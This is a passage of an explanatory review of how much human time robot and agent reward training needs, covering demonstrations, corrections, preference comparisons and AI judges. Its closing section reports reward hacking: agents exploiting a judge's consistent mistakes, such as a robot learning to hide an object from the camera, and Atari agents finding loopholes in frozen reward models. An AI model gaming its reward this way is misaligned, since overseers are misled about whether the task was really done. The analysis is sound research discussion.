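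Reward training may be able to start on a few easy tasks even when the average success rate is very low. One of Qu's Gemma models had learned only F separately and then seen 300 combined examples. Its average success rate started at 0.1%, the rate in DeepMind's example, and reached 23.4%. Its early successes all came from three of the 150 test problems, which it solved in about one attempt in 20.

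Software can wait for rare successes, but for a human judge the useful starting point depends on how long a judgment takes. An agent that succeeds 8% of the time in 55-second episodes makes a person wait about 11 minutes for each success. If each judgment takes an hour, the wait is more than 12 hours. In DeepMind's playroom, judging and demonstrating took the same time per success at a success rate of 50%. In general, this break-even rate is

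p = time to judge one attempt / time to demonstrate one success

For a maths solution that takes an hour to write and a minute to check, the break-even success rate is 1.7%. Below that rate, writing another demonstration takes less human time than judging attempts until one succeeds. Judging can still be worthwhile if people can see partial progress, or if the agent has to become better than its demonstrators.

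## Robots that imitate first and then practise

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at its training problems, and software scored all of them. A robot arm that took ten seconds per attempt would need almost 15,000 hours, or 20 months without a break, to make as many. A real robot can't run faster than real time, and in most systems a person has to watch it, put the objects back after each attempt, record whether it succeeded and take over when it gets stuck. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls human labour "a central bottleneck" in adapting robots to new tasks, because people have to repeat this work in every round of training.

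### About two hours of practice per skill

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, taught robot arms 12 skills, such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard and flipping an object in a pan. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns each skill separately:

1. An operator steers the robot for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A network learns from these to recognise success in the camera images.
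2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. It earns a reward only when the success detector fires, and the operator takes over with a hand controller when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from.

HIL-SERL departs from the order proposed in 2020 because it doesn't start from a cloned policy. It keeps the demonstrations in memory and draws half of every training batch from them and the operator's corrections, and the other half from everything that happened during practice. The robot can therefore learn which of the person's actions lead to success before it has ever succeeded by itself.

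For the memory card, the 20 demonstrations lasted at most ten seconds each, or about three minutes in total. Collecting examples for the detector took about five minutes, and practice took an hour and a half. If one operator stayed throughout, teaching the skill took a little over an hour and a half of human time, of which demonstrations made up only about 3%. The robot moved for only 53 minutes of the practice, and resets, pauses and computing took up the rest.

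After practice, the robots succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on every skill. Eleven of the skills took between 1 and 2.5 hours of practice, and the hardest, fitting a timing belt with two arms, took six hours. All 12 skills together took just under 24 hours.

For ten of the skills, Luo and colleagues also trained a policy by imitation alone, with the same number of attempts and about as many corrections. For the other two, where corrections are impractical, the comparison policy imitated 50 or 200 demonstrations. Imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average across all 12 skills, with rates of 95% for clipping a cable into place, 29% for the memory card and 2% for the timing belt. Human effort was similar in most of these comparisons, so the improvement over imitation came from letting the robot learn from reward. The robots that learned from reward also became faster, taking 5.4 seconds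 per task compared with 9.6 for imitation alone.

Three of the skills show what the human contributions were worth. The table gives success rates after practice.

| Human input | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| The full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is what we would expect from the 2020 argument for an agent that starts from scratch and is rewarded only for complete success. Nobody gave these robots partial credit, so the experiment doesn't show how much they could have learned from a patient judge who did.

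The second row shows that extra demonstrations can't always replace corrections, which start where the robot went wrong.

Luo and colleagues also tested methods that build on a cloned policy. They argue that a poor clone holds such methods back, but their figures don't establish this. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, one of these methods succeeded 75% of the time with the memory card and never with the dashboard. HIL-SERL did no better under the same conditions, with 48% and 0%, so the corrections may explain most of its lead.

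The success detector took over all the scoring during practice. A script reset the memory card after each attempt, but a person had to reset the cable by hand. People also had to watch the robot and step in when needed. By the end of practice the operators no longer needed to take over, but someone still had to watch to confirm this. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the learning algorithm then overestimates how well the robot is doing.

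Each of these policies can do only one task, from starting positions that vary by a few centimetres. Each new skill needs a new detector, new demonstrations and more practice. This approach is still in use. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes a newer method for robot arms that also begins with 20 demonstrations per task and relies on live corrections.

### Practice after tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations

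The robotics company Physical Intelligence follows the 2020 order more closely. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes in camera images and a written command and produces movements for a robot's arms. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks. It then imitated further demonstrations of one target task before it practised.

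People label each practice attempt a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success and a large negative number at the end of a failure. A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the total reward still to come. When an attempt is going well, V is roughly minus the number of steps left. The software then calculates the advantage of each action:

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

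Suppose V is −1,000 as the robot reaches for a sleeve. If V is −900 fifty steps later, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the network's prediction. If V has risen only to −980, the advantage is −30, so the robot is 30 steps behind.

The software marks high-advantage actions, usually about 40% of the practice data, and all human corrections as positive. The model trains on all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot works, it always receives the mark "Advantage: positive", so it produces the kind of actions that were marked positive in training. This method turns one label for a whole attempt into a label for every movement in it, whereas raters in DeepMind's Playhouse had to mark good and bad moments by hand.

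The table shows how much practice went into four tasks. The last column assumes that every attempt ran to the time limit for success.

| Task | Attempts without a person correcting | Attempts with corrections | Time limit | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 200 seconds | 33 hours |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry | 450 | 287 | 500 seconds | 102 hours |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | 200 seconds | 47 hours |
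| Assembling boxes | 1,200 | 720 | 600 seconds | 320 hours |

That comes to about 500 hours. Even if the demonstrations used in the first stage had lasted only 10,000 hours, they would have taken 20 times as long. But the demonstrations help with every task the company works on, while practice at making espresso does little to help a robot with boxes.

Practice roughly halved the failure rate on the varied laundry and on espresso, and more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. If practice halves a robot's failure rate to just under 10%, the robot was already succeeding about 80% of the time, so a label could carry about 0.7 bits from the first day of practice. Amin and colleagues rely on this early success because their robots find new solutions only through random variation and human corrections.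 The researchers consider this reasonable "when the initial imitation learning policy already takes reasonable actions".

Taking over to correct the robot disrupts its attempt, and even experts can't do it consistently or use it to teach speed. The robot was hard to correct when folding T-shirts because it was already nearly as fast as the person who had recorded the demonstrations. Two rounds of practice with labels alone still raised the number of shirts and shorts it folded per hour by 50%.

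In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, which it had often got wrong. After two rounds of practice, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper attributes this to reward without any corrections, but its appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections among the data collected for the test.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still do the labelling, correcting and resetting. The value function only spares them from judging individual movements. Comparing whole attempts also avoids this. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses such comparisons to adjust cloned robot policies, and reports strong results even when 30% of the comparisons are wrong. Physical Intelligence has since moved on to a newer general-purpose model, presented in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026).

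### Two people and twelve robots

Zhai and colleagues try to get the most improvement out of each hour of human work. In their system, two people look after 12 robots. A trained operator uses a remote control to take over robots that need help. The other person walks among the robots, watches for trouble, calls for takeovers and resets the scenes. This person sees the same failures recur on several robots and can start the next attempts in those difficult situations.

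One set of models predicts when a robot needs help and when it has finished. Another model, VLAC-CUT, cuts recordings of the robots' own attempts into pieces and labels them as progress, idling, movements that lead to failure, or recovery, so nobody has to sort through the recordings. Only the useful pieces go into the next round of training. With the same amount of human correction, adding these pieces improved success rates 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the corrections alone. On four real tasks, the robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% and completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks in a given time as before.

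The three systems divide the work differently:

| Job | HIL-SERL | π\*0.6 | HELP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an attempt succeeded | Success detector | People | A model that predicts completion |
| Correcting the robot | Operator beside the robot | Operator, in some attempts | Remote operator |
| Resetting the scene | Script or person, depending on the skill | People | Person on the floor |

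With two people for 12 robots, each hour of robot practice takes ten minutes of human work. At that ratio, 500 hours of practice would take about 83 person-hours.

One remote operator can cover 12 robots only if the robots are already fairly competent, because the operator can steer just one at a time. If each robot needs help 5% of the time, the 12 robots keep the operator busy for 60% of the day. At 10%, they need more help than one operator can give. Imitation can therefore save human time even when software does all the scoring, because it makes the robots need help less often.

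### Actions that a clone never tries

A cloned policy can succeed fairly often and still be a poor starting point for practice. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, explain why with a condition that they call demonstrator action coverage:

π(a|s) ≥ γ × π_β(a|s)

Here π_β(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the corresponding probability for the robot's starting policy. The condition has to hold for every action in every state. If γ is 0.1, the robot takes each action at least a tenth as often as the demonstrator would, so it may need ten times as many tries to take a particular action once. In general, it may need 1/γ times as many. This condition concerns single actions, whereas the coverage measures for language models concern whole answers.

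Suppose a part sometimes jams on its way into a slot. When it does, the demonstrator lets go and grasps it again 10% of the time, and pushes harder 90% of the time. If ten recordings include a jam, the chance that none of them shows the new grasp is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In that case, a clone that matches the recordings exactly always pushes harder when the part jams. If pushing harder never works, people can label failures for weeks without the robot finding out what would have helped.

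Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can ruin practice altogether. They construct two versions of a task that differ only in the effect of an action the clone may never have seen. If there are too few demonstrations, the recordings leave out something essential at least half the time, and no policy restricted to the clone's actions can then match the demonstrator. The clone's own attempts look the same in both versions, so a learner that sees only those can't tell which version it faces, however many it sees. This is a worst case, because a neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability is little better when each attempt takes a minute of somebody's time.

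Adding random actions everywhere restores coverage but spoils movements that the clone had learned well. To keep the clone's guaranteed performance, the engineer has to add less noise as the number of demonstrations grows, and the robot then needs more and more tries to take a missing action.

### Adding variety where recordings are scarce

Posterior behavioural cloning adds variety only where the recordings leave doubt about what the demonstrator does. It considers every policy the demonstrator might have, weights each by how well it explains the recordings, and averages them. With a fixed list of A actions, the result is

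probability of an action = (times recorded + 1) / (recordings of that state + A)

In the example with two actions, the new grasp gets a probability of (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 8.3%, even though nobody recorded it. If 1,000 recordings included a jam and none showed the new grasp, its probability would be only 0.1%.

Used alone, this average would make the robot unreliable. If a task has 20 steps and the demonstrator always does the same thing at each, a robot trained on ten recordings would follow the demonstrator through all 20 steps only 18% of the time. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore mix a little of the average into the ordinary clone. With a weight of 1/20 on the average, the robot strays at least once in only about 8% of attempts, and it tries the new grasp in about one jam out of 240. The demonstrator would try that grasp 24 times as often, but the ordinary clone would never try it.

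Such a mixture provably has the same performance guarantee as ordinary cloning, up to a constant factor. To produce most rare actions, it needs more tries than the demonstrator by a factor of roughly the number of actions plus the number of steps. No method with the same guarantee can reduce this factor much below the number of actions.

Robots choose from a continuous range of movements, so the software can't count actions. Instead, it trains a group of networks, each on a different random sample of the demonstrations, to predict the demonstrator's movement. Their predictions agree where recordings are plentiful. The more the predictions differ, the more noise the software adds to the recorded movements. The robot's policy then imitates the noisy recordings. This takes more computing than ordinary cloning but no extra human time. Christiano and colleagues had similarly used disagreement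 between reward models in 2017 to choose which clips to show people.

### Equal imitators with different results after practice

Wagenmaker and colleagues compared three starting policies on simulated tasks. In one set of tests, each policy made 2,000 attempts at a task, and a network learned from the successes and failures to estimate how promising each movement was. At every step, the robot then drew several movements from its starting policy and carried out the one the network rated most promising. The table shows success rates before and after this practice.

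| Task | Ordinary cloning | Cloning with equal noise everywhere | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0% → 68.1% | 68.0% → 76.1% | 69.7% → 81.3% |
| Can | 43.1% → 76.9% | 42.3% → 82.4% | 44.7% → 84.5% |
| Square | 17.9% → 54.4% | 17.8% → 54.2% | 18.1% → 56.8% |
| Average of 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2% → 36.3% | 20.9% → 47.6% | 23.5% → 63.4% |

On the kitchen tasks, the ordinary clone and the posterior clone started out almost equally good, but practice improved the posterior clone nearly three times as much. On Lift, the ordinary clone started slightly ahead but finished 13 points behind. The best imitator is therefore not always the best starting point for reward training, much as a language model with lower prediction loss can have worse coverage.

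The advantage was small on Square. On Can, equal noise everywhere did slightly better than posterior cloning when the robot had only 1,000 attempts. With two other training methods, posterior cloning needed about half as many attempts as ordinary cloning to reach a 75% success rate on some tasks. If a person has to watch and reset each attempt, practice would take about half as much of that person's time.

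On Lift, Wagenmaker and colleagues let one policy make the practice attempts and another supply the movements to choose from afterwards. When the ordinary clone practised and the posterior clone supplied the movements, the success rate was 82.7%, as good as when the posterior clone did both. When the roles were swapped, it fell to 29.4%. The robot did better because it had more movements to choose from once it could tell good ones from bad. More varied practice didn't help in this test, so the story of the jammed part doesn't quite explain the improvement. Methods that retrain the policy itself don't allow the two roles to be separated so cleanly.

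On a real robot arm, both kinds of clone learned from the same ten demonstrations of putting a toy ear of corn in a pot. They then made 100 practice attempts at that task and 100 at picking up a banana, a task nobody had demonstrated.

| Successes in 20 trials | Ordinary cloning | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Corn in pot | 3 → 5 | 7 → 13 |
| Picking up banana | 2 → 10 | 4 → 16 |

Both clones had the same number of demonstrations and practice attempts, so the better results took little or no extra human time. With only twenty trials, the difference on the banana could be luck, but the difference on the corn is less likely to be. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary clone still failed three times out of four at the one task people had shown it.

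## Cutting evaluation time without human demonstrations

The Interactive Agents Group wanted demonstrations because people can't usefully judge an agent that almost always fails. Other researchers have tried to solve this problem without recording human demonstrations. Some let the agent explore before a person watches it, while others learn more from each judgment or use software to judge the agent. If these methods work well enough, an agent may not need to learn from human behaviour first.

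### Exploring before anyone watches

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, also observed that a beginner's random movements are hard to judge. They considered demonstrations too hard to obtain, so they had the agent seek variety by itself. In this phase, the agent's reward for reaching a state s is

reward = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here sₖ is the k-th nearest state to s among all those the agent has visited, and ‖s − sₖ‖ is the distance between the two. For a simulated robot, a state is a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds. A familiar posture has close neighbours and earns little reward, so the robot keeps moving on to new ones. It does this for 10,000 steps without any human work before a person starts comparing one-second clips.

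PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. The algorithms in the 2017 experiments learned only from recent behaviour, which made them less sensitive to changes in the reward model. PEBBLE stores everything the agent has done and recalculates all the rewards whenever the reward model changes, so a few new human answers can change what the agent learns from all its past behaviour.

In most tests, a program chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 comparisons on three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward with the same learning algorithm. A new version of the 2017 method did not match the agent that its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with more comparisons. On a four-legged robot, recalculating old rewards helped considerably, and exploring first helped further.

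Simulated robot arms needed many more comparisons. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 for tasks such as pressing a button, and up to 50,000 for opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole. At four seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person about 56 hours. HIL-SERL, which starts with a few demonstrations, taught real robot arms most of its skills in under three hours each. The tasks and robots differ too much for a precise comparison, but for handling objects, exploration doesn't seem to take less human time than starting with demonstrations.

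Lee and colleagues also judged some clips themselves. They taught a one-legged robot a backflip with 50 comparisons, down from about 900 in 2017, and a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. No behaviour took more than an hour of human time. These numbers are low, but the judges had designed the system, and the paper doesn't measure how good the backflips were. It also doesn't test an agent that started from imitation, so it can't show whether that would save more time than their own starting method.

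### Teaching a reward model what failure looks like

An untrained reward model gives arbitrary scores, so it may rate aimless twitching highly until somebody's answers correct it. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, correct it in advance with bad behaviour, which is easy to produce. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training, has three steps:

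1. A robot moves at random for 50,000 steps, and software labels every step with the lowest possible reward, usually zero.
2. The reward model learns to predict these labels.
3. The agent trains briefly on the same data, which changes its behaviour. People then compare clips of the new behaviour and spend no time on the original twitching.

Some of the labels are wrong. Random movement never earned a simulated cheetah a reward above 0.007 per step, but it sometimes earned a four-legged robot almost 1. Muslimani and Taylor accept this error in return for a large amount of data that takes no human time to label. In 2018, the Atari researchers used good behaviour instead, automatically ranking an expert's clips above the agent's. Collecting bad behaviour doesn't require an expert, but it doesn't show the agent what to do, so the agent still has to learn that from the comparisons.

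Muslimani and Taylor added the method to PEBBLE and three related algorithms and tested each on nine tasks with a simulated judge. In 23 of the 36 combinations, the agent learned significantly faster or ended up significantly better, and it didn't do significantly worse in any of them. The original algorithms also received the random data, so extra experience alone doesn't explain the gain.

Sixteen people then trained agents to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart, using 40 or 48 comparisons per agent. Agents with the head start again outperformed PEBBLE alone in final performance or learning speed. People were told to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if both attempts were poor. This partial credit gave them something to judge from the beginning.

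Making 48 comparisons at four seconds each takes about three minutes, but a session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Each participant also read instructions, did a practice round, trained an agent with each method, and probably waited while the agents learned. A method that halves the number of comparisons may therefore save far less than half the person's time.

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from preferences, excluding work on language models, and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the authors. Many of the reported savings in evaluation time come from simulated judges, which answer instantly and aren't affected by fatigue.

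### Several comparisons from one correction

When a person takes the wheel from a learning driver, they show what to do and reject what the driver was about to do. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use both pieces of information in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. Their software predicts a simulated car's path over the next second, assuming it continues its current action, and draws the path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over.

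Suppose the car is heading straight for a barrier and the person steers left. The software records that steering left was better than going straight, both at the car's current position and at the next four predicted positions, which are closer to the barrier. Each step of human steering thus provides five comparisons, four of them about situations the car never reached. Training makes the person's action a⁺ more likely than the agent's action a⁻ by reducing the loss

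loss = −log σ(β × log[π(a⁺|s) / π(a⁻|s)])

As before, σ turns a score difference into a probability, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss applies directly to the policy, so the method doesn't need a reward model, but it assumes that the same correction would still be right a moment later. Looking further ahead covers more dangerous situations but makes this assumption less reliable. Looking four steps ahead worked best for driving.

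Five students with driving licences supervised the agents, steering for 2,900 of the 10,000 training steps. The agents then succeeded on 76% of test drives. The best earlier intervention-based method reached 46%, with 4,900 steps of human steering. An agent that cloned 20,000 steps of human driving never succeeded. Training took 12 minutes, and recording those 20,000 steps at the same pace would take about 24 minutes. The students also practised beforehand until they had completed ten successful runs in a row.

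This is strong evidence against recording first and correcting later, at least for small amounts of data. It doesn't show that an agent can do without human behaviour, because the corrections are short demonstrations, which the agent also clones. In tests with a software expert, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% without the comparisons and 4% without cloning. A variant that also used a policy cloned from 10,000 expert steps as a reference did no better, at 80%.

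All the experiments were run in simulation, and the saving was smaller on a harder task, teaching a robot arm to fit a metal ring over a peg. The software expert had to control the arm for 48,000 steps, about as many as with most of the other intervention methods, although the success rate was higher.

### Choosing which cases people judge

Comparisons with predictable answers provide little information, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recommends pairs with clearly different features but an uncertain outcome. It adds that software can choose which annotators to ask, since they differ in expertise.

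There are many ways to choose the pairs:

- Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrow the Swiss tournament from chess, in which players with similar records meet. When they could afford few judgments, it did better than the other methods they tested.
- Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose pairs in batches, so several people can answer at once instead of waiting for the model to update after every answer.
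- Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour pairs in which one response seems much better, because these make good training examples for a language model. They matched or beat standard methods with as little as a sixth of the annotated data.

The last approach conflicts with the advice to ask about uncertain pairs, because a pair that is hard to judge may be the most useful for training a reward model but a poor example for the policy to learn from. Careful selection doesn't always help either. In PEBBLE, it helped with the four-legged robot but not with easier walking tasks.

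*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines selection with an AI judge. OpenAI's GPT-4o first picks the better response in every pair, and a reward model learns from its choices. The software checks how strongly the reward model agrees with each choice. Strong agreement suggests an easy case, while weak agreement or mild disagreement suggests a hard one, which goes to a person. The software reverses GPT-4o's choice without asking anyone where the disagreement is strongest. The next reward model trains on the human answers, each repeated four times to give it more weight, and on the AI choices that look most reliable. The cycle then repeats.

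Xu and colleagues tested this on 161,000 pairs of chatbot responses and 93,000 pairs of summaries. People labelled roughly 9,700 of the response pairs (6%) and 6,500 of the summary pairs (7%). The table shows how often another AI judge preferred the resulting model to one trained by imitation alone.

| Source of the labels | Chatbot responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
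| GPT-4o plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus people on hard pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues collected no new human judgments for this study, which seems to show that people can skip more than nine judgments in ten and get a better model. They took labels from existing datasets and, because these contain many mistakes, trained a reward model on all of them and reversed the labels it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the labels for chatbot responses and 20% of those for summaries. The "human" labels in the experiment therefore came partly from a reward model, which had itself required the full set of human labels. With the original labels, the models trained on human labels alone scored lower, at 51.0% and 59.4%.

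Hard cases also take longer, as White and colleagues found. If a hard pair takes three times as long as an average one, 6% of the judgments take 18% of the time. That would still be a large saving, but only a test with people working from scratch can confirm it.

### A vision-language model as the judge

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces human judges with Google's Gemini model. The method, PLARE, shows Gemini three frames from each of two clips, along with a task description such as "to open the drawer". Gemini describes and compares the clips, then picks one. The robot's policy trains directly on these choices.

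Gemini made 10,000 comparisons in about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds each. People took about as long per comparison in 2017, so the only saving was the evaluators' time. Between 20% and 30% of Gemini's answers were wrong. Even so, the simulated robot arm succeeded 70% of the time on average over four tasks, compared with 52% for cloning and 78% for training on correct answers. Gemini's judgments therefore provided about two thirds of the improvement over cloning that perfect ones did. The errors made almost no difference to opening a drawer and sliding a plate, but they lowered success at sweeping an object into a hole by 18 percentage points.

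PLARE, however, learned from 2,500 recorded attempts, about half of them successful, so Gemini only had to help the robot tell good behaviour from bad. For two tasks on a real robot arm, a person recorded 100 attempts by steering the arm with a keyboard, and about 60 succeeded. Human time went into demonstrations instead of judgments. With so few recordings, the operator could also have marked each one as a success or failure with one more key press.

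### When the judge's mistakes become the agent's goals

The main objection to AI judges is that an agent learns to do whatever its judge rewards, even by mistake. Whether the mistakes are random or consistent matters more than how many there are. If a judge is wrong 25% of the time at random, a majority of 11 independent answers is right 97% of the time, and training on thousands of comparisons averages out the errors in much the same way. If the judge always prefers a gripper that hides the object from the camera, asking again produces the same wrong answer, and training teaches the robot to hide the object.

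AI judges can match people closely when the criteria are clear. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, an AI judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time about whether a response broke a specific rule, while people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which AI judges' agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

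Such figures depend heavily on whose ratings the judge is compared with. In one of the healthcare studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. A judge 64 times as large didn't close the gap. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so the crowdworkers apparently valued something different in the summaries. A laboratory that replaces its raters with an AI judge may therefore change whose preferences the agent learns.

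Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can share the same bias. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. They agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did, but their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. On one criterion, the annotators' exact scores barely agreed, so no judge could have matched them well.

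*RoboReward* (2026) finds that vision-language models are much worse at rewarding robot behaviour than at judging text or images. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that they can give the same robot behaviour contradictory rewards when the wording of the task changes. Agreement figures may also overstate a judge's safety, because they usually come from outputs that no agent has optimised for that judge. Agents in the Atari experiments found loopholes in frozen reward models, and agents could do the same with an AI judge that never changes. People still need to check samples of the agent's behaviour during training, which takes far less time than judging everything.

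### Rivals and additions to imitation

Of these methods, only PEBBLE's exploration and the use of random data can start an agent without any human behaviour. They are alternatives to imitation for solving the beginner's problem, and they appear to work well for simulated bodies with simple goals. They seem unlikely to solve it for DeepMind's playroom robot. Seeking unfamiliar states might lead the robot to scatter the toys in new arrangements, but would hardly teach it to answer a question. Random data would also help a cloned agent less, since that agent rarely moves aimlessly.

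Predictive Preference Learning is an alternative to the sequence proposed in 2020, because it collects human behaviour during training instead of beforehand. A laboratory could still use it to correct an agent trained by behavioural cloning, which should need fewer interventions than an untrained one.

The remaining methods are easy to combine with imitation. Recalculating old rewards, choosing informative pairs and using AI judges all work whatever the agent's starting policy. RLTHF and PLARE already depended on imitation or on recordings with many successes. AI judges weaken one argument for imitation, since nobody has to watch the failures, but they can't supply the successes that an untrained agent lacks.
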